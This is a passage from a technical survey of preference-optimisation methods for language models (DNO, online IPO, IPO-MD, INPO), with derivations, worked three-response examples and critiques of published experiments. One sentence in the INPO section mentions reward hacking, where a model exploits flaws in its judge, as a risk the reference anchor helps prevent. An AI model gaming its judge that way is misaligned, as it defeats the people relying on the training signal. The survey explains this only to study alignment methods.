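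The evidence for replay is stronger. The run without replay started from the fine-tuned checkpoint, so the proper comparison is with the full method started from the same checkpoint. Compared with that run, the length-controlled win rate fell by 9.9 points and the raw win rate by 3.5. Both win rates also fell against GPT-4-0613. This may be because the model returns to old faults once its new samples no longer contain them, but Tsai and colleagues examined only the scores, not the responses.

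Other settings mattered less. With 1, 3, 5 and 7 student samples per prompt, the length-controlled win rates were 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2%, even though the number of selected pairs rose from 6,733 to 68,819. Minimum margins of one to five points gave win rates between 36.6% and 39.0%. The five-point minimum left only 1,815 pairs, compared with 148,764 for the one-point minimum, but its win rate was 1.5 percentage points higher.

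Every figure comes from a single training run. The margin experiments, which were run with separate scripts and a cap on training steps, give some idea of how much that matters. The run with the default margin of two scored 37.7%, about six points below the full method in the table, which used the same margin. Chance or differences in implementation can therefore change the score as much as removing the teacher does.

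### Distillation or self-play

A student trained on GPT-4o's responses and ratings may improve through self-play or by imitating GPT-4o. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, give a reason to suspect imitation. They fine-tuned models on answers from GPT-3.5 and then applied DPO with preferences from GPT-4. The DPO step usually raised win rates by more than ten points, but fine-tuning alone on GPT-4's answers consistently did as well or better. They also found that pairs containing a teacher's response produced better models than pairs of the model's own responses.

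The original DNO experiments included a similar control, but with a different outcome. Rosset and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on the preferred responses, all from GPT-4-Turbo, and the length-controlled win rate rose by less than a point. Direct imitation therefore does not explain their DNO result. The re-implementation has no such control.

Distillation can also work through comparisons, since a pair in which the teacher wins shows the student what the teacher does differently. In the theory of the game, these pairs should have little effect, because the exact update limits how much more likely any response can become, so a text that the student would almost never write remains very unlikely. If the pairs help, it is because changing the model's weights to make the teacher's text more likely also raises the probability of similar texts that the student might write.

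The sample-count experiment separates the two sources best. With one sample per prompt, every pair compares a student response with a teacher response, so there are none of the student-only pairs that self-play produces. That run reached 44.9%, while the run with only student pairs reached 37.0%. On this measure, the teacher's responses account for most of the gain and the student pairs add nothing visible. The raw win rates are 39.7% and 40.9%, respectively, which would suggest that either kind of pair is enough. GPT-4o rated the responses in both runs, so even the run without teacher responses learned from GPT-4o's preferences.

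It is also unclear how much the repeated rounds contribute. More than half of Llama's gain in the main run, 7.3 of 13.6 points, came in the first round, before the student had faced an updated version of itself. Tsai and colleagues identify the missing control as continued training on the first round's pairs for as long as the full method trains.

Some of the measured gain may come from the judge favouring its own student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model on data from different large models, then had the large models judge the results. They compared each judge's win rate for its own student with the average from two judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the excess was 18.4% of that average when GPT-4o and Gemini had written the training responses, and 2.7% when the large models had only labelled pairs for DPO. For a win rate of 45%, that would be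 about seven points and one point, respectively.

DNO falls somewhere between these cases. GPT-4o labelled all the pairs in the main runs and wrote the winning response in 23% to 67% of them, depending on the iteration and the student. The bias may be a different size here, since Li and colleagues found almost none between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A judge from another model family would help show how large the bias is, but Tsai and colleagues did not use one.

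No run in either study tested the game on preferences that a scalar reward can't represent, which are the reason for using it. Rosset and colleagues call their annotator a best-effort model of general preferences because it sees all the candidates side by side. But it gives each response a single score, so the pairs for any one prompt are always consistent with a scalar reward and never form a cycle.

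The convergence guarantee is also untested, because it applies to the average of the policies from all rounds. Rosset and colleagues consider that mixture unrealistic to deploy and recommend keeping the checkpoint that does best on validation data. Tsai and colleagues also evaluated individual checkpoints.

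## Learning from yes-or-no labels: online identity preference optimization

Each win rate in the exact update is an average, so estimating it takes many comparisons. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) fits the same update using a single yes-or-no label per pair of responses. Azar, Rowland and colleagues designed IPO for fixed datasets in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues then applied the IPO loss to responses from the model being trained, and showed that this turns IPO into a method for the regularised preference game.

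### From win rates to a fixed margin

IPO starts with a fixed opponent μ, the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset, and looks for the policy π that maximises

P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π‖π_ref).

This is one player's side of the regularised game against an opponent that never changes. Write w(y) for the win rate of y against μ. In the solution, the log-ratio of each response is w(y)/τ minus a constant, and the constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt. If h(y, y′) is the log-ratio of y minus that of y′, the solution satisfies

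h(y, y′) = [w(y) − w(y′)]/τ.

REBEL would regress h onto an estimate of the right side. Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with the label I, which is 1 if the judge preferred y and 0 otherwise. Each comparison counts twice, once in each order, with targets of 1/τ for the winner minus the loser and 0 for the loser minus the winner. The average of the two squared errors is, up to a constant,

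( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ) )².

This is the IPO loss. It asks for the same gap between winner and loser in every pair, and a stronger penalty τ makes the gap smaller. (The form that Wu and colleagues compare with SPPO has a gap of 1/β, so their β corresponds to 2τ.)

IPO belongs to a family of objectives that apply an increasing function to the preference probability before averaging. It is named after the function it uses, the identity, which leaves the probability unchanged. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, DPO corresponds to using the log-odds, which go to infinity as the probability approaches 1. Azar and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two responses, one of which always wins. With a uniform reference and uniform sampling, DPO gives the winner all the probability for every τ, while IPO gives it σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1.

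In a small simulation with three responses, they labelled each pair once, with labels consistent with a single ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. Their other comparison is less convincing. In it, one of four responses beats each of the others 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured that response, while DPO favoured one that beats a single rival 99% of the time. This difference probably comes from the sample of comparisons or the optimisation, not from DPO's loss. If the pairs are sampled uniformly, a fully fitted DPO model also ranks responses by win rate, so it would favour the same response as IPO, which has a win rate of 69% against 50% for the other.

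### Why one verdict is enough

Replacing a difference in win rates with a label seems wrong. If A beats B 90% of the time, the IPO target for A minus B is 1/(2τ) for 90% of labels and −1/(2τ) for the other 10%, which averages 0.4/τ. But the win rates of A and B against the example's policy differ by only 0.26.

The labels work because least squares has to explain them with one score per response. Suppose both responses in every pair come independently from μ, so that every response meets the same mix of partners. At the minimum, each response's prediction errors average to zero over its partners. The average of h(y, y′) over partners is y's log-ratio minus the overall average log-ratio. The average target is [w(y) − 1/2]/τ, because averaging the preference for y over partners from μ gives y's win rate by definition. Therefore

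log-ratio of y = w(y)/τ + a constant shared by all responses,

which is the exact solution. Least squares projects the pairwise preferences onto differences between scores, and those scores turn out to be the win rates.

The table applies this to the A, B, C example. The policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) supplies both responses, and η = 1/τ = 1.

| Pair | Share of all samples | Mean label target | Fitted difference | Error |
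|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 30% | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| B minus C | 12% | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| C minus A | 20% | 0.1 | −0.11 | 0.21 |

The other 38% of samples pair a response with itself and have no effect. The targets around the cycle sum to 0.7, but the fitted differences must sum to zero. The fit spreads the 0.7 over the three pairs in inverse proportion to how often they occur, so the common pair A–B keeps most of its target and the rare pair B–C changes sign. The fitted values are exactly the differences in win rates that REBEL needed as targets. If the policy is also the reference, the result is the multiplicative-weights update. Zhang and colleagues use the projection this way in Iterative Nash Policy Optimization.

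Azar and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that, for *every* policy π, the expected loss with labels equals the expected loss with win rates plus a constant. The two losses therefore have the same gradient everywhere, even for a model that cannot represent the exact solution.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) makes the common criticism that IPO sets the same margin for every pair, which exaggerates close calls and understates clear ones. This is true of each label, but with many labels the solution has the right gaps, because opposing verdicts and comparisons with different responses average out. The criticism does apply to a dataset with one pair per prompt and one verdict per pair. There is then nothing to average within a prompt, so any averaging has to come from the model treating similar prompts alike.

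### When the pairs come from somewhere else

If both responses come from a different policy, IPO returns win rates against that policy instead. With a uniform sampler, the fitted differences in the example change from 0.26 to 0.17 for A minus B and from −0.15 to −0.03 for B minus C.

If the two responses in a pair come from different distributions, the responses that a given response is compared with no longer follow one fixed distribution, and the argument fails. With one response from the current policy and one from the uniform sampler, the differences are 0.21 and −0.10, which don't match the win rates against either distribution. Leaving out a pair is worse, and causes the same reversals as in Bradley-Terry rewards. Without C–A comparisons, for example, the fit puts A 0.6 above C, although the judge prefers C to A.

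Keeping only the best and worst of several samples also breaks the independence that the projection needs. Always labelling the higher-ranked response as the winner is a separate problem, which IPO handles better than DPO. With independent pairs, IPO's fitted scores are the responses' ranks instead of their win rates, but they stay finite, unlike DPO's.

The choice of sampler matters even when preferences have no cycles. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) construct transitive preferences for which the best response can be ranked anywhere except last, depending on the sampler. For example, suppose the best response beats every other narrowly, while the runner-up beats the third by a wide margin. If the sampler mostly draws the third response as the partner, the runner-up has the highest win rate. They prove that whenever one response beats all others, some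 sampler ranks it first, but no single sampler does so for all such preferences. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, and a wider class in which preferences strengthen with distance in the ranking, every sampler gives the correct order.

### Training on the policy's own responses

Online IPO makes one change. The policy in training writes both responses, a preference model or another judge compares them, and the IPO loss pulls the log-ratios towards the usual margin. The reference stays fixed. If training settles at a policy π, then π must be the IPO solution for data from π itself:

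π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

This means π is its own best reply in the regularised game, so it is the regularised Nash policy. In the example, with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the reference and τ = 1, that policy is about (0.545, 0.253, 0.202). The penalty is strong enough to keep it close to the reference and far from the unregularised Nash policy, (2/7, 1/7, 4/7).

The equilibrium, which Calandriello and colleagues call the minimiser of the online loss, minimises it only when the distribution of responses is held fixed. The policy appears in the loss twice, as the model whose log-ratios have to fit the labels and as the source of the responses. Training puts a stop-gradient on the source, so it treats each batch of responses as given data and ignores how changing the weights would change future samples. Changing the policy and the responses together could still lower the loss.

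At the example's equilibrium, the loss would fall if the model wrote B more often, even though B has the lowest win rate. A beats B so reliably that A–B labels are easy to predict, and writing B more often produces more of them. Without the stop-gradient, training would therefore reward the model for producing pairs whose labels are easy to predict.

With the stop-gradient, online IPO is self-play on average, because its average update points in the same direction as the policy gradient of Munos and colleagues with the current policy as the opponent. DPO lacks this property. IPO also makes better use of the two samples. The policy gradient changes the probability of one response and uses the other only as an opponent, while the IPO loss changes both probabilities. Its gradient averages two estimates, each treating a different response as the opponent. When both responses come from π, the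 two estimates have the same distribution, so averaging them cannot increase the variance. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which the variance is no higher, and that condition guarantees that it falls by at least half. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes online IPO as self-play, with a variance-reducing baseline from a group of two responses.

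### Reaching the fixed point

Even if we know where the updates would stop, we still need to show that they get there and work out how to minimise a loss whose data change with the model. The obvious approach is to generate a large batch, minimise the loss on it completely, and repeat. Each round then moves the policy all the way to the best reply to the previous one.

That can fail when the preferences form a cycle. In the example with τ = 0.05, the equilibrium is about (0.45, 0.07, 0.48). Starting from the reference, the procedure puts 95% of the probability on A in the first round, 74% on C in the second, 61% on B in the third, and 99% on A again in the fourth. With τ = 0.1, it spirals slowly inwards.

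Chen and colleagues analyse a general version of these rounds, in which the share of on-policy sampling and the share of the current policy in the reference can vary. With fully on-policy samples and a fixed reference, they guarantee convergence when τ is larger than half the spectral norm of the matrix of P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2, which measures how strong the preferences are. In the example, τ must be above about 0.23. This bound is conservative, since the oscillation near the equilibrium only starts below about 0.09. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also proves fast convergence for repeated best replies when a different norm of the preferences is below 1.

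Updating the reference to the current policy every round removes the fixed anchor. Chen and colleagues show that the equilibrium is then unstable at any step size when preferences form a symmetric three-way cycle. If the preferences are strongly transitive instead, the policy converges to always giving the top response. They call this collapse and count it as a failure because the model loses all its diversity. Always giving the top response is also the Nash policy of the game without a penalty, since that response beats every other.

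They ran the rounds on preference matrices built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, without training a language model. Each matrix compares four responses to one prompt, judging each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or verbosity. This gave 118 matrices with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Larger steps and a larger share of the current policy in the reference made the oscillations stronger on average for the cyclic matrices and reduced diversity for the strongly transitive ones. The cycles come partly from switching criteria between pairs, so their number is weak evidence of how often people's overall preferences form cycles.

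Taking one small gradient step per batch and then sampling again avoids the jumps. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, a linear approximation near the equilibrium shows that small enough steps spiral inwards for any τ above zero. This requires a constant supply of new responses and labels, which batched methods were meant to avoid. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* extends its convergence results for self-play gradients to online IPO with more general models. Another remedy keeps the large batches but penalises the new policy in each round for moving away from the current policy as well as from the reference. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) does this for image generators, because a full best reply can move too far in one step.

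### IPO-MD and the geometric mixture

IPO-MD borrows the blended opponent from Nash-MD. Both responses come from the geometric mixture

π̃(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−b) π_ref(y)^b,

where the mixing weight b runs from 0, which gives online IPO, to 1, which gives training against the reference alone. Since one distribution still supplies both responses, the projection works as before and returns win rates against the mixture. Training therefore settles at the policy that is the best reply to its own blend with the reference.

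That policy is not the equilibrium of the original game. Raising its formula to the power 1 − b and multiplying by π_ref^b shows that the *mixture* is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − b). With b = 0.125 the penalty is about 14% higher. Nash-MD avoids this bias in theory because its mixing weight is the step size times τ, which shrinks as 2/(t + 2) over the rounds. The language-model version, Nash-MD-PG, keeps b fixed and shares IPO-MD's fixed point. The two methods approach it differently, since Nash-MD-PG updates on responses from the trained policy and IPO-MD on responses from the mixture. (The formula that Calandriello and colleagues publish for IPO-MD's gradient omits a baseline term that vanishes only when b = 0. The fixed point is unaffected.)

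In practice IPO-MD approximates the mixture as Nash-MD-PG does, by blending the two models' predictions one token at a time. This can give different probabilities from the true mixture. Suppose both models open with "yes" or "no" equally often and agree on what follows "yes". After "no", the trained model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With b = 1/2, the true mixture opens with "no" only 37.5% of the time, because it favours responses that are likely under both models. The token-level blend opens with "no" 50% of the time, because its first-token probabilities don't account for the disagreement over what follows.

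Under this approximation, IPO-MD's loss still returns correct win rates against the sampling policy, because the token-level blend is a single distribution that supplies both responses. However, the result that the blend is the equilibrium of a game with penalty τ/(1 − b) no longer holds. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same geometric mixture in an algorithm for whole conversations.

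### The 2024 summarisation experiments

Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of several losses on summarising news articles. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned to summarise. A preference model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries, scored pairs of responses during training. It gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, and the loss weighted the two orders of each pair by those probabilities. For IPO this means regressing h onto (p − 1/2)/τ, where p is the preference model's probability that the first response wins, so the experiments did not test learning from single yes-or-no labels.

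They trained each method with three random seeds and used PaLM 2 to compare the resulting models on 2,000 prompts per match. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the method in the row won. SLiC is a variant of DPO with a hinge loss, and RL is a policy gradient on a learned reward.

| | IPO-MD | DPO | SLiC | Nash-MD-PG | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 79.1 |
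| IPO-MD | – | 60.0 | 59.4 | 60.8 | 77.8 |

The standard deviations range from 0.4 to 3.8 points, so online IPO and IPO-MD are indistinguishable and both are clearly ahead of the rest. The margin over RL is less meaningful, because the settings and checkpoints for every other method were chosen based on their results against one fixed RL model.

Calandriello and colleagues conclude that the two IPO methods are closer to a Nash optimum. Wins over five other trained models don't fully support this conclusion, because nobody trained an opponent to exploit the IPO models. The lead over Nash-MD-PG also doesn't isolate the benefit of updating both responses, because the two methods were trained toward very different policies. IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG have the same fixed point at the same τ and b, but the best settings found were τ = 1 for IPO-MD and τ = 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG.

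The value τ = 1 is puzzling. At an exact equilibrium, log-ratios differ by at most 1/τ, so the policy can beat its reference at most σ(1/τ) of the time, or 73% at τ = 1. Yet online IPO won 79% of its comparisons with an RL model that had been chosen for its performance against the reference. PaLM 2, which judged those comparisons, was not the judge used in training, so the figures don't strictly conflict. But they suggest that the trained model was not at the equilibrium of the τ = 1 game, or that the code scaled the log-ratios differently from the formula.

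Mixing also helped less than in the earlier experiments of Munos and colleagues, where Nash-MD-PG with b = 0.125 beat plain self-play in 59.2% of comparisons. IPO-MD with the same b won only 48.5% against online IPO. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all their Nash methods, while Calandriello and colleagues tuned each one, and mixing may matter less once the other settings are right. But mixing usually improved IPO-MD in a further sweep with a lower learning rate.

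The online versions of IPO and DPO performed far better than the offline ones. Calandriello and colleagues caution that the set-up strongly favoured online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries and so produced useful pairs from the first step. IPO and DPO performed about equally at weak penalties, but IPO's win rate dropped much faster as τ grew. This fits the argument that IPO's penalty remains effective when preferences are nearly certain.

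IPO-MD has since been used outside preference tuning for chat. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a version of it among its training methods, on the grounds that DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL penalty, while a preference probability cannot exceed 1.

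## Iterative Nash Policy Optimization: mirror descent with a pairwise squared loss

With large batches, online IPO moves the policy all the way to the best reply in every round, so the policy may never converge when preferences form a cycle. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) also uses large batches and yes-or-no labels, but it moves the policy only part of the way to the best reply. Zhang and colleagues derive INPO by applying mirror descent to the regularised game. The resulting update keeps the new policy close to both the current policy and the fixed reference policy.

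### From the game to the loss

Against the current policy πₜ, a player in the regularised game wants to maximise P(π ≻ πₜ) − τ KL(π‖π_ref). Mirror descent replaces this objective with a linear approximation at πₜ, in which each response y has the reward

w(y) − τ log(πₜ(y)/π_ref(y)),

apart from a constant. The second term is a charge on responses that the current policy writes more often than the reference does, and a subsidy for those it writes less often. The next policy maximises the average reward minus β KL(π‖πₜ), with β = 1/η. This is the usual RLHF problem with πₜ as the reference, so the solution multiplies πₜ(y) by the exponential of η times the reward. Collecting the powers of πₜ and π_ref gives

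πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η w(y)) / Z.

The first two factors form the same blend of policies as in Nash-MD, but INPO measures win rates against the current policy instead of the blend.

Z cancels, as before, when the update is written for two responses to the same prompt. Let

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − ητ log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) − (1 − ητ) log(πₜ(y)/πₜ(y′)).

The exact next policy satisfies h(y, y′) = η [w(y) − w(y′)] for every pair, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no other policy does. As in IPO, a single label can stand in for the difference in win rates if both responses are independent samples from πₜ. The loss on a labelled pair is then

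( h(y_w, y_l) − η/2 )².

This is the IPO loss with the blend as its reference. Each frozen model scores every response once, and the loss uses only a weighted sum of the two log-probabilities, so nobody has to normalise the blend or sample from it. A round has four steps:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask the judge which one is better.
3. Minimise the loss over the whole batch.
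4. Make the result the current policy and leave the reference as it was.

In the first round, πₜ and π_ref are the same model, so τ drops out of h. The reference has a separate effect only from the second round on.

### One step on the example

In the running example, the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their win rates are 0.60, 0.34 and 0.49. With a uniform reference policy, η = 1 and τ = 1/3, the blend gives the current policy's log-probabilities a weight of 2/3 and the reference's a weight of 1/3.

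| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Blend with the reference | 0.444 | 0.316 | 0.241 |
| Win-rate factor | 1.82 | 1.40 | 1.63 |
| New policy | 0.491 | 0.270 | 0.239 |

Without the reference, the same step gave (0.549, 0.254, 0.197). Including the reference reverses the direction in which the probabilities of A and C change. Before training, h for A over C is (1/3) log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.31, because the policy favors A over C more than the reference does. The target is only 0.11, so training lowers A relative to C even though A wins more often.

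The equilibrium π* of this regularised game is about (0.42, 0.25, 0.33). The step moves the policy π closer to it, reducing KL(π*‖π) from 0.047 to 0.023.

### Why there are two anchors

According to Zhang and colleagues, anchoring to the current policy keeps the updates stable, while anchoring to the reference policy helps prevent reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its judge. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same two roles in a related method.

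The update can also be written without the linear approximation. It maximises

P(π ≻ πₜ) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) − (β − τ) KL(π‖πₜ).

The weights on the two penalties add up to β, and ητ is the fraction of that total placed on the reference policy. When ητ = 1, there is no penalty for moving away from the current policy, and the update is the full best reply of batched online IPO. When ητ = 0, only that penalty remains, which gives the multiplicative-weights update.

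Either anchor alone can fail when preferences form a cycle. In the example with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the reference and τ = 0.05, repeated best replies kept circling. INPO also overshoots when the reference's share ητ is 1/3, the value Zhang and colleagues used, but its swings shrink. A's probability is 77% after the first round, falls to a low of 35% in the seventh and rises to a peak of 52% in the eleventh, as it approaches its equilibrium value of about 45%. Near that equilibrium, the swings shrink as long as the reference's share is below about one half.

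Using the current policy alone doesn't work either. Every response in the example wins half the time against the unregularised Nash policy π*, so each multiplicative-weights update moves the policy further from π*. The update increases KL(π*‖πₜ) by log Z − η/2, which is also the error SPPO makes by replacing log Z with η/2. Regularising towards the reference therefore both limits drift and makes the last policy converge.

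*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* studies when the pull towards the current policy is unnecessary. It gives a condition under which repeated best replies converge, which compares τ with the part of the preferences that no score can explain. For stronger cycles, the paper proves that the last policy converges fast under a two-step version of mirror descent that keeps the pull. Its authors know of no way to get such a guarantee in general without the pull.

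### What the theorems guarantee

Both of INPO's convergence theorems assume that |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| ≤ B for every response y and every policy π the algorithm reaches. C denotes the larger of Bτ and 1.

The first theorem bounds the duality gap of the average of the policies from T rounds. Let D be the largest KL divergence of any allowed policy from the starting one. With a fixed step size of √(D/T)/C, the gap is at most a constant times C√(D/T).

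The second theorem covers the last policy, and rests on the inequality

KL(π*‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*‖πₜ) + 8C²η².

The proof compares πₜ with the equilibrium policy π*. Since π* does at least as well as πₜ in the regularised game, the win rates cannot on balance move the policy away from π*. The penalty for leaving the reference policy removes a fraction ητ of the remaining distance, and the last term is the error from taking a step of finite size. With a fixed η, the bound therefore stops improving at about 8C²η/τ. Zhang and colleagues remove this limit by shrinking the step over time. With η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t, the distance after T rounds is at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)).

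The boundedness assumption holds automatically for exact updates that start from the reference. Each round multiplies the existing differences between log-ratios by 1 − ητ and adds at most η, so no difference can exceed 1/τ. Therefore B is at most 1/τ and C is 1. A trained network only approximates these updates, so its log-ratios have no such limit.

The guarantees are too loose to be very informative about the published runs. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds with a fixed step size of 200 (0.005 in their notation) and τ ≈ 0.0017. At those values the floor is about 960,000, but the reference policy, where training starts, is at most 1/(2τ) = 300 from the equilibrium. Even with the shrinking step, the bound would take about 38,000 rounds to fall below 300. In the small example above, the inequality guarantees only that the distance is below about 8, while the actual distance fell to 0.023.

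The theorems also assume that every update is exact, with the true win rates and a model that can represent the solution. Zhang and colleagues left the finite-sample analysis to future work. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) have since constructed a case where the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/τ.

### Training on the best and worst of eight

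The proof that labels can replace win rates requires two independent samples from πₜ. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead sampled eight responses to each prompt and trained on the best and the worst. When the judge was a reward model, they chose the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. When it was a preference model, they chose the two through a knockout tournament, then had the model compare them directly and dropped the pair if the supposed best response lost.

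Training on best-and-worst pairs changes what the regression learns, even when the judge ranks all responses in a strict order, as a reward model does. With such a judge, a response's win rate is its percentile among the current policy's responses, and the exact update gives it a score of η times that percentile. Regression on independent pairs recovers this linear relationship. Best-and-worst pairs have the same target score difference of η/2, but almost all of them combine a response near the top with one near the bottom. A model can nearly fit them all by giving every response well above the median a score of η/4 and every response well below it −η/4.

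The table shows the least-squares solution for a continuous range of rewards, measured from the median response. The last two columns show, on a common scale, how strongly the first gradient step of the first round pushes a response up.

| Percentile | Exact score | Score from best-and-worst pairs | First push, independent pairs | First push, best-and-worst pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
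| 60 | 0.10η | 0.22η | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 75 | 0.25η | 0.25η | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 90 | 0.40η | 0.25η | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.50η | 0.25η | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Selecting pairs distorts the update in opposite directions at the start and end of training. Early on, it concentrates the update on the very best and worst responses. After a complete fit, the policy would hardly distinguish a response at the 75th percentile from one at the 100th. The published runs were probably closer to the early case, because a step size of 200 sets a target gap of 100 between log-ratios. If so, selection makes training more aggressive at the extremes than the theory prescribes.

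When preferences form a cycle, selection can also reverse labels. Suppose eight samples from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) enter the tournament, and the outcome of every comparison, including the final one, is drawn independently using the example's probabilities. The table gives the results for η = 1 in the first round.

| Pair | Judge prefers the first | First is the winner in the training pairs | Exact target | Fitted difference |
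|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 90% | 99.7% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| B, C | 70% | 30% | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| C, A | 60% | 30% | −0.11 | −0.23 |

The judge prefers B to C, but C is the winner in most of the B–C pairs that reach training. B seldom wins the tournament because A usually eliminates it. The reversal does little harm here because B has a lower win rate than C. All three fitted differences have the right sign, but each is about twice as large as it should be, as if η were nearly 2.

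The final comparison keeps 88% of the A–B pairs but only 45% of the A–C pairs and 36% of the B–C pairs. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair and never declares a tie. If its preferences are transitive, the tournament finds the true best and worst of the eight responses, and the best must beat the worst. The filter therefore discards a pair only when the judge's preferences among the eight contain a cycle, which is the kind of preference that motivated the game. A real preference model may also produce ties, or change its verdict when the order of the responses changes. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pairs they dropped.

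### Removing the reference term

To test whether the fixed reference helps, Zhang and colleagues set τ to zero and repeated the three rounds, starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model. The table shows percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard, and MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Judge in training | Reference term | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
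| Preference model | removed | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| Preference model | kept | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |
| Reward model | removed | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
| Reward model | kept | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a clear margin. But with the preference model, the gain on AlpacaEval is one point, and the sampling error of a single score near 42% on 805 prompts is about 1.7 points. Both models answered the same prompts, so the difference is somewhat more reliable than this error suggests, but each score appears to come from one training run. When Nan and colleagues trained INPO three times at each of four step sizes, the standard deviation of the AlpacaEval score across runs ranged from 0.4 to 2.9 points, depending on the step size and the judge. All six comparisons in the table favour the reference term, which is some evidence that it helps, but they involve only two pairs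 of models.

With these settings, the term should have only a small effect. The first round is the same with or without it. At τ ≈ 0.0017, the penalty for a policy with a KL divergence of 30 from the reference is equivalent to only five percentage points of win rate. The term also changes the gradient little. If earlier rounds have raised the winner's log-ratio to the reference by 30 more than the loser's, h starts at 10 instead of 0, which reduces the distance to the target of 100 by a tenth.

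The ablation also changes how far the policy is supposed to move. With ητ = 1/3, the exact update after three rounds weights the successive win rates by 4/9, 2/3 and 1 (times η), a total of about 2.1. With τ = 0, all three weights are 1, so the total is 3. Removing the reference therefore raises the total by about 40%, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention retuning η to compensate.

Moving the policy further may itself lower the scores. Nan and colleagues trained INPO from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. With step sizes of about 133, 267, 533 and 1,067, the trained models averaged 45.8%, 44.2%, 39.6% and 26.8%. At the largest step size, every run ended below the starting model on all four of their measures. The reference's share was one third at the smallest step size and two thirds at the others, so a larger share did not prevent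 the decline. A run with τ = 0 and a smaller η would show whether the benefit in the ablation comes from the reference or from moving the policy less.

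## Estimating win rates from sampled responses

INPO can learn from a single comparison per pair of responses, but the theoretical version of DNO, the preference version of REBEL, and SPPO need an estimate of each response's win rate against the current policy πₜ, or of the difference between two win rates. These methods sample K responses to a prompt from πₜ, and a preference model or a general language model compares them with each other. Because the samples are independent, a response's average result against the others is an unbiased estimate of its win rate, as long as the model's judgments are accurate.

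### What each scheme costs

Comparing all pairs takes K(K − 1)/2 judge calls, and each verdict counts towards two estimates. The table compares this with schemes that use less compute. It also counts the responses given to the judge, since a language model's compute depends on the length of its input.

| Scheme | Judge calls | Calls for K = 8 | Responses read for K = 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
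| All pairs | K(K − 1)/2 | 28 | 56 | a win rate for every response |
| Swiss tournament | (K/2) log₂ K | 12 | 24 | an approximate ranking |
| Knockout for best and worst | 3K/2 − 1 | 11 | 22 | one winner and one loser |
| Separate pairs | K/2 | 4 | 8 | one verdict per pair |
| Side-by-side scoring | 1 | 1 | 8 | a score for every response |

Wu and colleagues could compare all pairs because they used only five responses and a small judge, PairRM. Zhang and colleagues used the knockout for INPO. With eight responses, it needs four comparisons in the first round, three among the winners, three among the losers and one between the two finalists. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) points out that a strong candidate can be eliminated early if it meets a difficult opponent, but reports that this was rarely a problem in practice.

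A Swiss tournament pairs responses that have the same record so far and eliminates none of them. In *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, it cut the comparisons per query from 11,175 to 1,500 but ordered about 6% of the pairs differently. *ArenaRL* (2026) tested several formats for training agents and found that double elimination with a random draw ranked attempts less faithfully than single elimination with a seeded draw, although both used about two comparisons per attempt. More comparisons do not always help. In the document-ranking experiments of *BracketRank* (2026), single elimination beat a full round robin, which the paper attributes to noise from the extra comparisons. Averaging independent errors should have reduced the noise, so the cause was probably systematic errors by the judge or the method of combining its verdicts.

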